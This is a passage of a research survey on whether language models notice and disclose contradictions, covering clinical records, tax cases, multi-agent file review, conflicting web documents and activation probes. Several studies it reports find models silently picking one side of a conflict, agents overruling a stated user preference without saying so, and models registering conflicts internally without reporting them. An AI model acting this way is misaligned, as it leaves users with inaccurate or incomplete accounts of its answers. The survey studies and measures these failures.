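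Longer reasoning did not reliably help. All the models wrote more reasoning before wrong answers than before correct ones, though this doesn't show that long reasoning causes errors, since hard scenes probably produce both. An instruction to think step by step helped only the smallest of the five models that got it. Yuan and colleagues found that the extra reasoning often stayed on a single pair. In one scene, GPT-4.1 wrote 111 tokens, considered one item of evidence and answered wrongly, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1,418 tokens, narrowed the evidence down to three candidates and answered correctly.

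Accuracy fell as the number of inference steps rose, but the number of possible pairs made no clear difference. In these games, which had up to about 300 pairs, models had more trouble connecting two records than choosing among many pairs. That may not hold for a file with thousands of pairs, few of them written to be interesting.

These scores come from models released by early 2025, and there are signs that they do not carry over to later models. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), researchers gave models contradictory descriptions of where places lie on an invented map. The models had to either work out how two places relate or point out the inconsistency. GPT-4o pointed it out in 15% of 380 cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 58%, but OpenAI's o4-mini in 99%. Relations on a map are much more explicit than a remark about Christmas, so the 99% is weak evidence of how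 o4-mini's successors would do on the games.

### Clinical notes against hospital tables

Outside security work, where investigators cross-check logs from different sources, the closest real example of checking prose against records comes from hospitals. Doctors and nurses write notes in prose, while the hospital's database stores measurements, prescriptions and procedures in tables. A nurse might write that a patient's blood pressure was low overnight and improved with fluids. To check that, a model has to find that night's readings, know what counts as low, and see whether the pressure rose after the patient received fluids.

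*Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) presents a benchmark for checking clinical notes against database tables. Eight annotators compared 105 real notes with 14 tables and labelled 8,042 items mentioned in the notes, such as drugs, symptoms and measurements. They labelled 2,195 of the items (27%) inconsistent, meaning that the tables did not support them. The share was 42% in discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, and about 16% in physicians' and nurses' notes. These figures include missing entries as well as contradictory ones, so a true statement in a note counts as inconsistent if nobody entered the information in the database.

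They also built a system for the task, EHR-Inspector, which works in four stages:

1. It splits the note into segments and converts expressions such as "postoperative day 3" into dates.
2. It lists the items in each segment that the tables might contain, out of more than 14,000 kinds.
3. It drops past history and future plans, because the tables mostly cover the current stay.
4. It searches the tables for evidence on each remaining item and labels the item consistent or inconsistent.

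With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as its language model, EHR-Inspector found and correctly labelled 77% of the items in discharge summaries, 80% in physicians' notes and 73% in nurses' notes. An earlier system, CheckEHR, scored 49%, 28% and 38% with the same model. Another model marked the results, accepting clinically reasonable alternatives to the annotators' answers. Under stricter marking, EHR-Inspector scored 69%, 73% and 65%.

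These figures count consistent and inconsistent items together, so none of them is a detection rate. About 84% of the items in physicians' notes are consistent, so a system that found every item and called them all consistent would score about 84% there, above EHR-Inspector's 80%, without catching any errors. The benchmark's labels are enough to calculate separate detection and false-flag rates, which would be more useful to a hospital.

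Kwon and colleagues also examined 100 errors from each of the four language models they tested. The most common error was a premature conclusion, in which the model stopped searching the tables before it had enough evidence. This can cause errors with either label, because the model may stop at one abnormal reading and miss a later one that supports the note, or stop at one reading that agrees and miss one that conflicts.

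### When the record may be out of date

A disagreement between a person and a database does not show which of them is right. Suppose a patient tells a health coach that he stopped taking a drug that his medical record lists as current. The record may simply be old. Pugh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents*, built a system at the health company Verily that keeps the patient's statements and the medical record apart, so that neither overwrites the other. One component turns the conversation into short memories. Another compares each new memory with the record and puts it in one of four categories:

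- **Agreement:** the statement fits the record.
- **Contradiction:** the statement directly conflicts with the record.
- **Gap:** the patient reports something medically relevant that the record lacks.
- **No clinical relevance:** the statement concerns something like a step goal.

The researchers tested the system on 243 invented coaching sessions with planted discrepancies, mixed with 432 real sessions from 26 patients. The medical records were synthetic. When given the correct memories, GPT-4o detected 205 of the planted discrepancies (84.4%). It classed 29 of these as contradictions and 176 as gaps, so the 84.4% mainly measures how well it notices missing information.

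GPT-4o flagged no contradictions in the real sessions, which Pugh and colleagues take as a sign that it does not invent conflicts. That interpretation is reasonable, but the result is weak evidence of good judgement because the system rarely used the contradiction label even where the researchers had planted discrepancies.

GPT-4o's detection rate dropped from 84.4% to 70.8% when it had to write the memories itself. As a result, it missed ten discrepancies that posed a safety risk. In one kind of error, the system merged a statement about medication into a general memory about the patient's lifestyle and lost the name of the drug, so the comparison step had nothing to compare. The newer GPT-5.4 did worse, detecting 73.3% with correct memories and 56.4% with its own, apparently because it was more cautious about flagging anything.

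### Bringing the records together

In all of the tasks above, the model must bring the two records together before it can compare them, and sometimes that step is most of the difficulty. In *TWIST* (2026), a proposed benchmark for assistants that remember earlier conversations, three models detected every contradiction when they were given only the relevant excerpts. The deployed system in the same test, which had to find the evidence itself, detected 42%.

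However, supplying only the excerpts can lead a model to report false contradictions, because two sentences can look incompatible without the surrounding text that explains them. In cases designed to look like contradictions without being any, Claude correctly reported no contradiction 50% of the time when it saw only the excerpts and 92% of the time when it saw the full conversation. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern and reported the most false contradictions with the full conversation, so more context does not always help.

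Distance alone does not necessarily keep a model from finding a contradiction when both statements are in its context. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026), researchers inserted 120 contradictions into long stories, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported all of them, including those whose conflicting statements were about 101,000 words apart. The contradictions were blatant, and the researchers caution that the result does not extend to subtle ones.

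Many current systems divide the reading among several copies of a model, which makes it less likely that any one copy sees both records. A lead model assigns documents to workers, and each worker reads its share and reports back. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, measured how this affects the detection of contradictions. They planted 73 numerical conflicts in the files of 11 legal review tasks by changing a figure, such as a company's revenue, in some folders but not others. They then asked GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 to write reports on the problems they found in the files. The request did not mention contradictions.

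| Who reads the files | Both figures read by someone | Conflict flagged in the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model alone | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Workers only, each with its own share | 68.7% | 13.2% |
| Lead model, which may also use workers | 62.8% | 24.2% |

Dividing the files among workers led the system to read more of the conflicting figures but flag fewer of the conflicts. Most of the loss occurred when workers reported back. A worker who has seen only one version of a revenue figure has no reason to include it in a summary. When the workers had collectively read both figures in a conflict, their reports included both only 35.2% of the time.

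When a single worker had read both conflicting figures, the system flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, compared with 22.5% for one model working alone on the same cases. When the figures were split between workers, the system flagged 10.0%, compared with 18.9% for the single model.

Even when the lead model received both figures, the final report often failed to flag the conflict. It flagged 52 of 72 conflicts when both figures came from the same worker, but 6 of 35 when they came from different workers. Part of this gap probably arises because a worker that reports both figures has often already flagged the conflict to the lead. Zhang and colleagues did not assign figures to workers at random, so they cannot separate that effect from the difficulty of connecting two reports.

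Results were best when the lead could read the files itself and choose when to use workers. With this setup, the lead had access to both figures in 54.8% of cases, more than twice the share it flagged.

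## Contradictions that go unmentioned while the model answers a question

Zhang and colleagues' requests for reports on legal files didn't mention contradictions, and most real requests don't either. A model that flags few conflicts in response to such requests may be unable to find them, or it may not be looking for them. Researchers can tell which is true by giving one model the same evidence twice, once with a question to answer and once with an instruction to check the evidence. Sadowski and Chudziak did this with tax cases in September 2026.

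### One tax case, solved and then checked

The study started from 91 cases in SARA, a collection of short invented cases for testing whether programs can apply US income tax law. Each case gives facts such as income, marriage and children, and asks how much tax someone owes. Each model received the statute, the case and the question, and had to return one dollar amount, or an empty value to abstain. An amount within 10% of the true figure counted as correct, and each model answered the whole set three times.

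Sadowski and Chudziak then damaged the cases in two ways:

- **Contradictory facts (108 cases).** A program inserted a sentence that negates a stated fact, such as "file jointly" for a couple who file separately, at least one sentence away from the original. The conflict concerns marital status in 49 cases, filing status in 38 and dependents in 21.
- **Missing facts (78 cases).** A language model rewrote the case without a number that the calculation needs. For example, the text still mentioned that Alice had income, but no longer gave the $39,212.

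They checked every case by hand and removed those without a real conflict, such as "does not file jointly" next to "files separately". The 108 contradictions come from 59 of the 91 cases, because one case can have several facts to contradict. The table gives percentages averaged over the three runs.

| Model | Correct on undamaged cases | Abstained, fact missing | Abstained, facts contradictory | Gave the undamaged case's answer despite the contradiction |
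| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | 96.7 | 64.5 | 1.2 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus (Alibaba) | 93.4 | 27.4 | 14.8 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 91.6 | 92.3 | 4.6 | 76.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 89.4 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 29.7 | 59.8 | 7.4 | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 17.9 | 85.0 | 43.2 | 7.4 |

The first four models were accurate on undamaged cases. When a contradictory sentence was inserted, they abstained 0% to 15% of the time, gave the same answer as before 63% to 76% of the time, and gave some other amount 19% to 32% of the time. Some of those other amounts probably follow the inserted sentence, which would also be silent resolution, but in favour of the other side.

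GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did badly even on undamaged cases, perhaps because they did not reason step by step and the format left no room for arithmetic. Claude abstained on 16.5% of the undamaged cases and 43.2% of the contradictory ones. Sadowski and Chudziak attribute the 43.2% rate to general uncertainty, because Claude's errors were about as large on both sets. But that comparison covers only the cases Claude answered, and the higher abstention rate may mean that it caught some of the contradictions. The two sets also contain different mixes of cases, which could explain part of the increase.

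All six models abstained more often when a fact was missing than when two facts clashed. Sadowski and Chudziak also stress that the models almost never gave the original answer when a number was missing (at most 1.3% of the time). That is weak evidence of caution, since a model can hardly compute the right tax on an income it doesn't know. The abstention rates are a better comparison, and by that measure Qwen3.7-Plus handled missing facts poorly too, often answering $0 instead of abstaining.

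Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a missing number stops the model because it can't complete the calculation, while a contradiction supplies a value for every step, so the model can pick one and carry on. They couldn't test this because they saw only final answers, but work on models' internal activations, such as *Hidden Commitment* (2026), suggests that a model can commit to one of two conflicting documents without telling the user. The missing facts were all numbers and the contradictory ones were all categories, so the kind of fact may also have affected the results, and the study can't separate this from the effect of a fact being missing or contradictory.

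In the second half of the experiment, each model received the same statute, case and question in a separate request, but only had to choose one of three labels for the facts: nothing wrong, a fact missing, or a contradiction. The four accurate models now flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. GPT-5 mini, which had calculated $6,621 for the couple described as filing both jointly and separately, reported a contradiction in this check and identified the two conflicting statements.

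### An automatic check and its price

Sadowski and Chudziak built this second request into the system as what they call a contradiction gate:

1. The model solves the case and returns an amount or an empty value.
2. In a parallel request, the same model labels the facts.
3. If the label is "contradiction", the system discards the amount and abstains. Otherwise it passes on the model's answer.

| Model | False flags on undamaged cases | Accuracy lost on undamaged cases (points) | Contradictions flagged | Abstained on contradictory cases with the check |
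| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.5% | 5.1 | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.7% | 0.4 | 75.3% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0 | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.4% | 4.0 | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0 | 68.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.4% | 0.0 | 77.2% | 78.4% |

With the check, every model abstained on 70% to 83% of the contradictory cases. The accurate models gave the undamaged case's answer on only 11% to 15% of them, down from 63% to 76%. The check adds one request per case, and its false flags lose some correct answers. Claude's false flags didn't reduce its accuracy because it had already got those cases wrong.

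Solving each case again doesn't work nearly as well. Sadowski and Chudziak also tried a method that abstains whenever a model's three runs on a case disagree. It caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged 3% to 14% of the undamaged cases. However, four of the six models ran with randomness turned off, which makes their runs similar, so more varied runs might catch more.

The check works only because it ignores the "fact missing" label. The models gave that label to 80% of the undamaged cases, for example because the text did not state the taxpayer's age or itemised deductions. A system that abstained whenever the check found any fault would have withheld most of the correct answers.

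The four accurate models flagged contradictions about dependents least often, at 30% to 59%, compared with 95% to 97% for filing status and 78% to 83% for marital status. GPT-5.2 flagged 6% of those about dependents. Without the dependents cases, the four accurate models' detection rates would be between 86% and 89%. "Has a child" and "has no dependents" are a defeasible conflict, because a child counts as a dependent only after passing tests of age, residence and financial support. A model may therefore be right not to call this a contradiction, but a tax adviser would still want to know about it, since whether the child qualifies can change the tax. The rates for dependents are also imprecise because there were only 21 such cases.

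The study covers one area of law, and its cases are much tidier than real client files. Every inserted sentence directly negates a stated fact, unlike the backup02 case, where the reader has to infer the conflict from two times. The checker is also the same model as the solver, so the two may miss the same things. Most of the six models have successors, which may behave differently.

### When the format leaves no room for a remark

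The required output format also limits what we can conclude from the solving result. In conversation, a model could usefully answer, "The file says both jointly and separately; I assumed separately, which gives $6,621," but here it could return only a number or nothing. Sadowski and Chudziak chose this format because tax software might read the number directly and because it prevented vague wording from obscuring whether the model had abstained.

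The problem also occurs outside tax. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents, which are models that act by sending commands to other programs, on conflicts between a user's remembered preference and a written procedure. In 887 runs the model settled the conflict by issuing a command, and in 876 of those it wrote no text. In 354 of the 506 runs that did produce text, the model mentioned neither the conflict nor the source it had overruled.

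*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), which studies memory conflicts, has a more encouraging result. A system that returned only a short answer was wrong without any warning on 69.2% of records with a Qwen model and 26.4% with a Llama model. When the models also had to state the text's claim, their own answer from memory, and whether the two conflict, they gave fewer wrong answers. The output flagged a conflict in 49.7% of the wrong answers that remained for Qwen and 38.3% for Llama.

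### How many flags would be right

In the tax study, contradictory cases outnumbered undamaged ones. In a real set of files contradictions would probably be much rarer, and so a smaller share of the flags would be right. If *c* is the share of files with a contradiction, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-flag rate, the share of flags that are right is

*c* × *d* / (*c* × *d* + (1 − *c*) × *f*)

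Pooled over the six models, the check had a detection rate of 77% and a false-flag rate of 2.5%. For 10,000 files, those rates give:

| Files with a contradiction | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 770 | 225 | 77% |
| 1 in 100 | 77 | about 248 | 24% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 8 | about 250 | 3% |

If 1 in 100 files contained contradictory facts, the check would stop 77 answers that rest on them, miss 23, and withhold answers for about 248 files without contradictions. That may be worthwhile if a clerk can dismiss a false flag by reading two sentences, but it isn't if each flag sends the file back to the client.

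If 1 in 100 cases contained a contradiction, the false-flag rate would have to be below about 0.8% for at least half the flags to be right. Qwen3.7-Plus had a rate of 0.7%, but that is two false flags in 273 checks, so its true rate could easily be several times higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no false flags on the 91 undamaged cases, but its true rate could still be about 3%, in which case only about one flag in five would be right. The study doesn't show which row of the table applies to real tax files, because the researchers created all the contradictions themselves.

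### Questions answered from conflicting documents

Models answering in free text can warn that their sources conflict, but in 2024 they seldom did. In WikiContradict, Hou and colleagues gave five models two contradictory Wikipedia passages and a question whose answer depends on which passage is right. Human graders marked the answers to 48 of the questions, giving full credit only to those that presented both versions as conflicting and preferred neither. An April 2024 version of GPT-4 earned full credit on 3 of the 48 questions (6.3%), or 5 (10.4%) when the prompt told it to take account of conflicting information. The same instruction helped Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 much more, raising its score from 10.4% to 43.8%. Most of that gain came on explicit conflicts, where its score rose from 13.3% to 60.0%, compared with 5.9% to 17.6% on implicit ones.

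When asked to find any contradiction between the passages, GPT-4 found it and gave a reasonable explanation in about 88% of cases. Hou and colleagues also tested passages that they had edited to agree. GPT-4 confirmed only 44% of those as free of conflict, and made up reasons why the others conflicted. The gap here resembles the one in the tax study, but much of the 88% may come from a tendency to report a contradiction when asked for one. The contradiction label in the tax study was far more selective, although the tax cases were also simpler.

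Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, studied larger groups of documents. The dataset has 1,635 yes-or-no questions that web pages answer both ways, such as "Does caffeine improve long-term memory?", with about nine documents per question. Naphade tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini 2.5 model. To test conflict awareness, Naphade prompted the models to label each document as supporting "yes" or "no". The models detected the conflict more than 89.8% of the time and put documents on the correct side more than 76.2% of the time.

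The second figure is more informative because every question in the dataset has documents on both sides, so a model that always reported a conflict would score 100% on detection. Both figures come from models that had to sort the documents, so they don't show how often a model would mention a conflict unprompted.

Models that could sort the documents still weighed them badly. In one test, every document opposed the answer the model had given without evidence. The model changed its answer for 63% to 68% of questions when it saw several different documents, but for 70% to 77% when it saw several rewordings of one document. Someone could exploit this by planting a false account several times in different words. The model changed its answer less often when it started from one document on each side, and repetition influenced Llama 3.1 70B less, but the effect did not disappear.

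A user can't easily find such an influence by asking the model about it afterwards. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document would change its decision most if removed, and then removed the documents one at a time to check. The model had named the right document for 26% of 200 questions.

Some models are also more likely than others to leave conflicts between a document and their own knowledge unmentioned. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), GPT-5.4 flagged these conflicts much more often than the other four models. Every model was much more likely to keep its own answer when it flagged the conflict, but some, particularly Gemini and Qwen, sometimes flagged it and still adopted the document's answer. The models were misled most on a set of psychology questions, where they also flagged conflicts least often.

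### Reports on disputed topics

A longer text may acknowledge a conflict in one sentence and ignore it in the next, which a single verdict on the whole text would hide. *ConflictScore*, which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Microsoft published in June 2026, therefore works claim by claim:

1. A language model splits the text into small factual claims.
2. It compares each claim with each document separately and decides whether the document supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. Support for part of a claim is enough, so a carefully qualified claim can agree with documents on both sides.
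3. A claim with documents on both sides is contested. The main score is the share of claims that are contested, so a text with four contested claims out of six scores 0.67.
4. A second score measures the balance of the evidence. For each claim, it divides the number of contradicting documents by the number that either support or contradict the claim, and then averages the results.

Earlier accuracy measures pool the documents and count a claim as accurate if any one of them supports it, so the same text could get a perfect score.

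The researchers tested the second step on 2,293 claims with documents from existing datasets. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 90.1% of the contested claims and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others. The researchers examined 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to wrong labels in the datasets, so the method's true accuracy may be somewhat better than these rates.

Three models then wrote three-paragraph reports on 100 topics, using web pages that disagree. With a plain request, the share of contested claims was 51% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 53% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 54% for Qwen3 32B. Adding an instruction to be cautious, hedge and acknowledge conflicts lowered these shares by only one or two points. A longer set of rules, which told the models to attribute information and state conflicts explicitly, did no better for the two GPT models and raised Qwen's share to 56%.

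The reports did not necessarily hide half of the disagreements, because the method can count claims as contested even when a report discloses the conflict. If a report says "One study found a benefit and another found none," the method may split the sentence into two claims, each of which the other study contradicts. The researchers suspect that their longer rules pushed models towards sentences of this kind. The scores therefore show that the instructions barely reduced the number of contested claims, but someone would have to read the reports to find out how many failed to disclose a conflict.

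*ConflictScore* gave clearer results when used as feedback. The test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, with two possible answers each. A model answered from ten search results, was told which of its claims were contested, and answered again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%. A prompt that only encouraged attention to the evidence raised it to 86.8%. Three other models gained 1 to 2.5 points. On the questions where the method found a conflict, Gemini corrected 74% of its 50 wrong answers and changed only 3% of its 171 right answers to wrong ones.

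In one example, feedback about a conflict turned a correct answer about chewing gum in Singapore into a wrong one. The model (unnamed in the example) first answered that only importing and selling gum are illegal. After the feedback, it followed the majority of pages, which stated that chewing gum was illegal too. Knowing about the conflict did not help it judge which pages to trust, and the method gives every document the same weight. Research agents face the same difficulty and can adopt false conclusions from their sources.

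### When a mention is the right response

In 2025, Cattan and colleagues tested whether models follow their recommendation to warn about some kinds of disagreement between documents and not others. In one case, some pages gave the number of visitors to the International Space Station as 258 and others as "over 260". A response that presented these as rival claims failed, even though it disclosed a difference, because the right answer was the newest figure, 279 as of March 2024.

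The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning mode on, responded in the way that suits each kind of disagreement. For the middle column, the model first had to predict the kind. For the last column, the researchers told it the correct kind.

| Kind of disagreement | Plain request | Kind predicted first | Correct kind supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
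| Compatible answers about different things | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated or false source | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Opposing opinions or research findings | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

Opposing opinions are the only kind of contradiction where the response must set out the disagreement, and the plain request worked badly for them. The model either gave a single viewpoint or gave several while strongly favouring one. Yet across all the questions, the search results supported 96% of the factual statements in its answers. Every sentence in an answer can therefore be well supported while the answer still leaves out one side of a dispute.

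Having the model first predict the kind of disagreement doubled its success on opposing opinions. As in the tax study, the remedy was an explicit step in which the model looks for a conflict. The drawback was similar too, with success falling slightly where the sources agreed. In their sample of errors, Cattan and colleagues found that models often hedged in such cases or mentioned several possible answers. Predicting the kind of disagreement was also hard, and the best of the five models tested on it was right 65.3% of the time.

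Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the responses, including its own, so its scores may be too high. Its grades matched human judgement on 89% of a sample of 100. Nearly all the questions in the row for outdated or false sources involved outdated sources, so that row provides almost no evidence about planted accounts.

### The same gap with conflicting instructions

Models also leave conflicts between instructions unmentioned. Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models two opposing roles of equal authority, such as favouring the buyer and favouring the seller. When asked directly whether the roles were compatible, the models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of answers. While carrying out tasks in those roles, they stated it in only 22%, hinted at some tension in another 36%, and ignored it in 42%. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested requests that nobody can satisfy, such as one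 for an email of exactly five sentences that must also have at least ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified nearly all such conflicts when asked to look, although its published scores imply that it also reported a conflict in about 26 of 100 consistent requests. When asked only to carry out requests with one or two conflicts, it told the user about them 45% of the time, while GPT-4o went ahead without comment in 97.5% of cases. With an added prompt to look for conflicts and ask the user to clarify them, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of the requests with one conflict, up from 1%, but also on 40% of the consistent ones. The four models given this prompt, all from 2024, asked needless questions on 22% to 53% of consistent requests.

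## What the model registers internally and what it says

A model that answers without mentioning a conflict may have missed it, or it may have detected it and left it out. Asking the same model again with an instruction to check the evidence, as in the tax study, doesn't distinguish these cases, because it shows only that the model can find the conflict when told to look. Some researchers therefore examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each stage of processing a text, to see whether they differ when the evidence conflicts.

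### How a probe works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes thousands of numbers for every token and passes them to the next layer. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations to test what information they carry. Building one for conflicts takes five steps:

1. Collect pairs of inputs, one with a conflict and one without. In the backup02 case, one version of the log would give the account's creation as 03:15 and the other would put it on the previous evening.
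2. Run the model on every input and save the activations from one layer, usually at the last token, because the model can draw on all the earlier text there.
3. Train a linear classifier on most of the pairs. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get one score. Training adjusts the weights so that conflicting inputs score higher than consistent ones.
4. Score the inputs that were left out of the training.
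5. Repeat for every layer.

The classifier is linear to limit what it can compute itself. A more powerful one might extract the two times from the activations and compare them, which would show that the model had stored the times but not that the model had compared them.

The usual measure is AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen conflicting input scores higher than a randomly chosen consistent one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Unlike a detection rate, AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff score for counting an input as conflicting.

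### Wrong answers, readable conflicts

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues compared models' answers with their activations on ContextConflict, a dataset of 5,781 samples. About 70% of the samples come unchanged from existing datasets. For the rest, GPT-5 wrote conflicting evidence or added dates.

| Type | Samples | What conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misinformation | 1,004 | Some of the evidence is false |
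| Inferential | 787 | Different lines of reasoning lead to different conclusions |
| Temporal | 960 | Each claim is true, but at a different time |
| Granularity | 1,020 | Compatible answers differ in how specific they are |
| Perspective | 1,010 | Sources take opposing stances |
| Ambiguity | 1,000 | Several people or things share a name |

Many of these cases are not strict contradictions. One temporal question is which university Alvaro Mata attended in 2030. According to one text, he was at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s, and according to a press release dated December 2038, he had been at Macquarie University for 14 years. Both can be true, and the model only has to work out that he arrived at Macquarie in 2024.

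The first three types have a single correct answer. The table gives the percentage that each model got right.

| Model | Inferential | Misinformation | Temporal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 43.6 | 61.5 | 68.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.3 | 54.6 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.4 | 38.6 | 65.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.1 | 51.4 | 64.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 35.7 | 51.8 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.4 | 46.0 | 49.7 |
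| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8 | 27.5 | 19.5 |

None of the seven models, all from 2024 or 2025, reached 50% on inferential conflicts, though flaws in some questions may have lowered the scores. One question is whether the choral conductor Miroslav Venhoda loved music. The evidence includes a statement that people who write books on musical practice, as he did, are often enthusiastic about music, and another that scholars may study chant for historical reasons. The official answer is "uncertain", but the instructions allow that answer only if the evidence leads to conflicting conclusions. Here the evidence merely leaves the question open, so a model that took the instructions literally would have no correct option.

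Yang and colleagues then trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and repeated the main analyses on GPT-OSS-20B. For most types of conflict, the probes' AUC exceeded 0.85 in the middle to late layers. The probes could detect temporal and ambiguity conflicts earliest, and inferential and misinformation conflicts in deeper layers. Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer than one in five temporal questions correctly, yet a probe could identify from its activations which inputs contained a temporal conflict. The researchers conclude that models often detect conflicts internally.

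The signal was weaker for implicit conflicts. Probes did well on debates where each source states its position outright, but were near chance on news articles that slant the same event differently without directly contradicting each other. They also did worse on logic puzzles that require several steps of inference than on those where two conclusions openly conflict. A conflict that no source states, like the one between the backup02 records, may therefore produce a weaker internal signal.

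### The pull of the first document

For the other three types, a good answer is a summary that covers all the evidence. Yang and colleagues used Shapley attribution to measure how much each piece of evidence contributed to a summary. They gave a small language model different subsets of the evidence and calculated the probability it assigned to the summary each time. A piece's contribution is how much adding it raises that probability, averaged over every combination of the other pieces.

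In Llama 3.1 8B's summaries, the first piece of evidence received 69.0% of the credit on ambiguity conflicts, 38.4% on granularity and 35.0% on perspective. If credit had been split equally, it would have received roughly 34%, 19% and 22%, based on the average number of pieces. Earlier evidence also received more credit in the other six models. The first piece still received the most credit after the researchers shuffled the order, which suggests its position matters more than its content.

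The size of the effect is less certain. The small model that assigns the credit may be biased towards early text. Two people who rated the contributions by hand agreed with the method about as often as they agreed with each other, but agreement was only moderate (a kappa of about 0.5).

Yang and colleagues also found the pull in the activations, and tried to counter it with steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations while it writes:

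1. Using a fifth of the samples, run the model on each piece of evidence alone and average the activations. This gives a neutral centre that favours no piece.
2. Run the model on all the evidence together. The activations lie closer to those for the first piece than the neutral centre does.
3. Subtract these activations from the neutral centre and average over the samples, which gives a direction leading away from the bias.
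4. On the remaining samples, add a small step in that direction for every token the model writes.

They compared this with an existing method that makes a model rely more on its context in general. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model and method | Inferential | Misinformation | Temporal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no steering | 24.8 | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general context steering | 34.2 | 31.8 | 34.7 |
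| Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards the centre | 37.0 | 35.4 | 38.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, no steering | 35.7 | 51.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, general context steering | 42.1 | 52.6 | 65.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, steering towards the centre | 45.7 | 56.0 | 64.1 |

Steering towards the centre nearly doubled Llama's accuracy on temporal conflicts. General context steering, which doesn't address position, achieved 54% to 79% of Llama's gains, so much of the improvement may come from the model attending more to the evidence as a whole. Steering made Llama's summaries more balanced on all three types of conflict, but made GPT-OSS-20B's slightly less balanced on granularity conflicts. The method needs access to a model's activations, so users of closed models such as GPT-5 can't apply it. Even when it improves an answer, the model may not tell the user about the conflict.

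### A vegetarian orders a cheeseburger

de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, compared probes with what models said when asked directly about coherence. They used 25 pairs of short stories, 18 of them from a psychology experiment on human readers. The two stories in a pair are identical except for a passage in the middle. In one pair, Tim puts on old faded jeans before going out, and only in the incoherent version is he on his way to a formal restaurant. Since the sentence about the jeans is the same in both versions, a probe at the end of it can't rely on the wording of that sentence.

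The researchers trained probes at the end of the clashing sentence and at the end of the story. They also asked each model to rate the story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variations of the request.

| Model | Probe accuracy at the clash | Probe accuracy at the end | Accuracy from ratings | Mean rating, coherent / incoherent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0% | 66.7% | 59.4% | 6.26 / 6.03 |
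| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2% | 81.7% | 76.5% | 6.47 / 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0% | 68.3% | 72.0% | 6.63 / 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8% | 81.7% | 70.7% | 6.21 / 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85.0% | 60.0% | 51.7% | 6.17 / 5.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.2% | 62.5% | 73.7% | 6.17 / 5.00 |

Probes applied at the contradiction did much better than the models' ratings, which de Langis and colleagues take as a sign that models can register incoherence without being able to report it. But the comparison favours the probes, because the researchers placed them where they knew the contradiction was. The models gave their ratings after reading the whole story, and probes applied at that point did much worse. For Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, the ratings separated the stories better than the end-of-story probe did. With only 50 stories, any of these figures could easily be off by ten points.

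The drop between the clash and the end has at least two possible explanations. The model may lose the information as it reads on, or it may keep the information at the earlier sentence and still be able to look back at it. In the second case, a probe at the end would miss it.

Qwen3 8B and R1-Distill-Llama 8B, which reason before answering, still showed a gap between what they registered internally and what they said. Qwen3 also sometimes flagged problems that weren't there. For example, it flagged as odd that a character called Bill did extra workouts before and after his walks.

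The probes also did better when an event broke the expectations of a setting, such as someone wearing jeans at a formal restaurant, than when a character acted against an established trait, such as Mary the vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger. Human readers spent about the same time on both kinds of sentence. De Langis and colleagues suggest that models learn in training how people dress for restaurants, but can learn that Mary is a vegetarian only from the story. The creation time of backup02 also appears only in the supplied evidence.

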